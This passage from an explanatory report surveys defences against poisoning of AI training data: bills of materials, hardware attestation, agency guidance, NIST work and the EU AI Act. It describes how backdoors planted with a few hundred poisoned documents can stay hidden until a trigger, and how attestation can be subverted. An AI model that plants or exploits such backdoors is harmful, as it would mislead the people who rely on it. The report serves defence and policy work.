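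Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a tool from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, to generate bills for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. Every bill had the required structure, but the fields specific to AI were often weak or empty. The tool collects only what developers declare, and most declare little about their data. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 7.1% of about 1.9 million models on Hugging Face named their training datasets.

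A bill of materials filled in after training can also be wrong. Erfan and colleagues mention AIBoMGen, a system that writes and signs the bill during training and includes hashes of the data. This makes mistakes less likely, but users still have to trust the machine that ran the training.

### Attestation and confidential computing

Hardware can provide some of that trust. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor. Other software on the machine, including the operating system, can't read or alter a program running there. Running sensitive work this way is called confidential computing. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program ran on which inputs.

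For a training run, the statement could take this form:

attestation = signature by the chip on [hash of code, hash of dataset, hash of settings, hash of checkpoint]

A developer could then no longer claim to use a clean dataset while training on a different one, because the chip would have signed the hash of the data the program used. AICert, another system that Erfan and colleagues describe, combines the training settings, dataset hashes and outputs in this way. A related system, Atlas, adds a public log of each step in a model's history.

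Hardware attestation makes chip security part of data security. Anyone who extracted the chip's signing key could produce false statements about any dataset. An attacker could also interfere with the calculation without changing the inputs, as in GPUBreach and DeepVenom. A manufacturer could undermine the attestation by hiding a Trojan in the chip. Attestation is still useful, but a buyer who relies on it has to trust the chip and its maker as well as the developer.

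Banerjee and Aarne consider training much harder to verify than a finished model. An operator can regularly compare a running model with a known hash, but the weights change at every training step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. An operator could save every version instead, but a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB at 16 bits per weight, so copies from 100,000 steps would take 1.4 million GB. If training were exactly repeatable, an auditor could rerun selected stretches between a few saved checkpoints, but Banerjee and Aarne say this needs more research.

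### Official guidance

The most detailed official advice is NSA, CISA, FBI and partners' *AI Data Security* (2025), from agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends ten steps, several of which apply to stages the example dataset goes through. It advises organisations to keep a signed ledger of data changes that nobody can rewrite, have each person who revises the data sign the revision, and process data in protected hardware. If stored data fails its check before training, it advises them to stop and audit the whole database. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says organisations are "encouraged" to review the guidance, so it is not compulsory.

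The guidance also advises buyers to ask for formal certification that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. Harrison said organisations were forming to provide this kind of assurance. Because the certification covers only known compromises, a supplier could honestly certify a dataset that contains 250 undiscovered poisoned documents.

Web crawls are the hardest case because no trusted curator checks the pages and there is no approved original to compare them with. The agencies suggest trusting a claim only if it appears on many different websites. That would defeat someone who controls a few sites, but it might help an attacker who posts the same comment on thousands of them, or a network like Pravda that reposts its own articles. The agencies advise organisations that can't check web data properly not to use it for now. Developers of large language models have not followed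 that advice. Common Crawl was used in JoyAI-LLM Flash, for example.

Some of the agencies' advice is now dated. They recommend adding clean data to "outnumber" the poison so that the model forgets it, but five months later, Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data made little difference to a backdoor. The guidance also treats an abrupt change in performance as a sign of an attack and a gradual one as a sign of outdated data, but a backdoor may cause no visible change until someone uses the trigger.

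In the United States, NIST finished its taxonomy of attacks in March 2025. It gives engineers common terms and describes possible defences, but doesn't require any. NIST is also preparing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security measures to AI. These may carry more weight, because federal agencies have to work from that catalogue. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline of one overlay from January 2026, but no finished overlay. NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to the National Law Review, NIST's separate Cyber AI Profile extends organisations' checks on suppliers to the provenance and integrity of data.

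Security teams also use two public catalogues to describe attacks in the same terms. OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language models has an entry for data and model poisoning. MITRE ATLAS has separate entries for poisoning training data, manipulating a model and publishing a poisoned model. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and the Oxford research centre GCSCC, uses both to classify its case studies. It also cites a voluntary technical specification, issued by the European standards body ETSI in April 2025, that sets baseline security requirements for AI.

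### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of medical devices, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data, which the article calls data poisoning, or pretrained components, which it calls model poisoning. A company that builds a high-risk system on a downloaded model therefore has to consider whether the model was tampered with before it was downloaded.

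The article doesn't require signatures, bills of materials or any particular test, and the phrase "where appropriate" leaves open how much is enough. It also doesn't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the summary as a partial standard for provenance. Buyers can learn from the summary what kinds of sources a developer used, but outsiders can't use it to check for 250 added documents.

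| Document | Status | What it asks about training data |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, with duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Measures against data and model poisoning, where appropriate |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Law for general-purpose models | A public summary of the training data |
| NSA, CISA, FBI and partners' guidance | Recommendation | Signatures, hashes, a provenance ledger and supplier certification |
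| NIST overlays | In preparation | Controls for training data and weights, among other things |
| ETSI specification | Voluntary standard | Baseline security for AI models and systems |
| NIST taxonomy, OWASP and MITRE ATLAS entries | Reference works | Nothing compulsory |

Some researchers want governments to do more. Hershkovitz recommends that agencies require provenance and integrity controls when developers create datasets and models, instead of waiting until deployment. Banerjee and Aarne prefer voluntary NIST frameworks, along with government-led exercises in which security companies try to poison leading models.

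### How many organisations do this

Model developers have started to sign their releases. Kliukovkin reports that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue under an open specification. These signatures don't cover the training data. The people who run models often don't check signatures, because platforms such as KServe leave that step to them. Delay is a poor reason to skip the check, because computing the hash while a model downloaded added less than 0.1% to the delivery time in Kliukovkin's tests. Checking it in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%.

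Tracking training data adds work. Banerjee and Aarne write that many of the measures they recommend slow researchers down, and that companies have little commercial reason to accept this. None of the large closed laboratories appears to publish a signed record linking its training data to a released model. They may keep such records internally, but Banerjee suspects that some developers, in their hurry, skip even simple checks on their checkpoints.

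Model hubs mostly scan uploaded files for malicious code, not for backdoors in the weights. Smith and Ingram advise users to verify checksums or signatures and to test a downloaded model in isolation. They also complain that the AI community cares more about performance than security.

There is little evidence about buyers. Plexal and GCSCC surveyed 18 people from 13 organisations before a workshop on AI supply chains that they had all agreed to attend. About 14 of them (78%) said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and about five (28%) said it had changed vendors because of problems with trust or compliance. The published results don't show whether training data played any part in those changes.
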